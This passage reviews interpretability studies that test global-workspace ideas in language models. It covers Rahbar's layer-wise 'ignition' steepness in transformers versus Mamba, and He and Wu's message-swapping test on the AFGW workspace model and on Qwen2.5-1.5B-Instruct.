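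Rahbar measured ignition differently, by training a simple classifier on each layer and fitting an S-shaped curve to its accuracy. The average steepness was 130.0 in ordinary transformers and 68.7 in Mamba models, which have no attention. Rahbar interprets the difference as a sign that Mamba lacks global broadcasting. But by the paper's formula, the transition spans 4.39 divided by the steepness, which is 0.03 layers in the transformers and 0.06 in Mamba. One accuracy value per layer can't distinguish two jumps that are both much shorter than a layer. The predictions that steepness would increase with model size and with input strength also failed. The failure on input strength matters more, because ignition in the brain depends on the strength of the stimulus.

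None of these measurements shows which component combines the information. He and Wu (2026) designed a test for this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* and applied it to AFGW, a small language model whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. The model needs both pieces of information to answer "Where is the football?"

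In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu took the first module's message from the second story and inserted it while the model was processing the first. There are three possible outcomes:

| What the second module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on an answer that the first module has already worked out | Kitchen |
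| Combines the holder's name with its own memory | Hospital |

In 97% of 2,048 such cases, the model gave the answer that requires combining information. The inserted message worked by changing what the second module looked up. When He and Wu restored the module's original queries but left the message in place, the model went back to its original answer in all but one case.

Two other workspace models, which differed only in their training data, had the same accuracy and responded the same way to ablation, but one passed on finished answers while the other combined information. The ablation and noise experiments on the synergistic core can't make this distinction either. The test carries over to pretrained transformers, since He and Wu also used it at a known point of communication inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Applying it to the most synergistic heads would first require finding out what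 information each head sends and which components use it.
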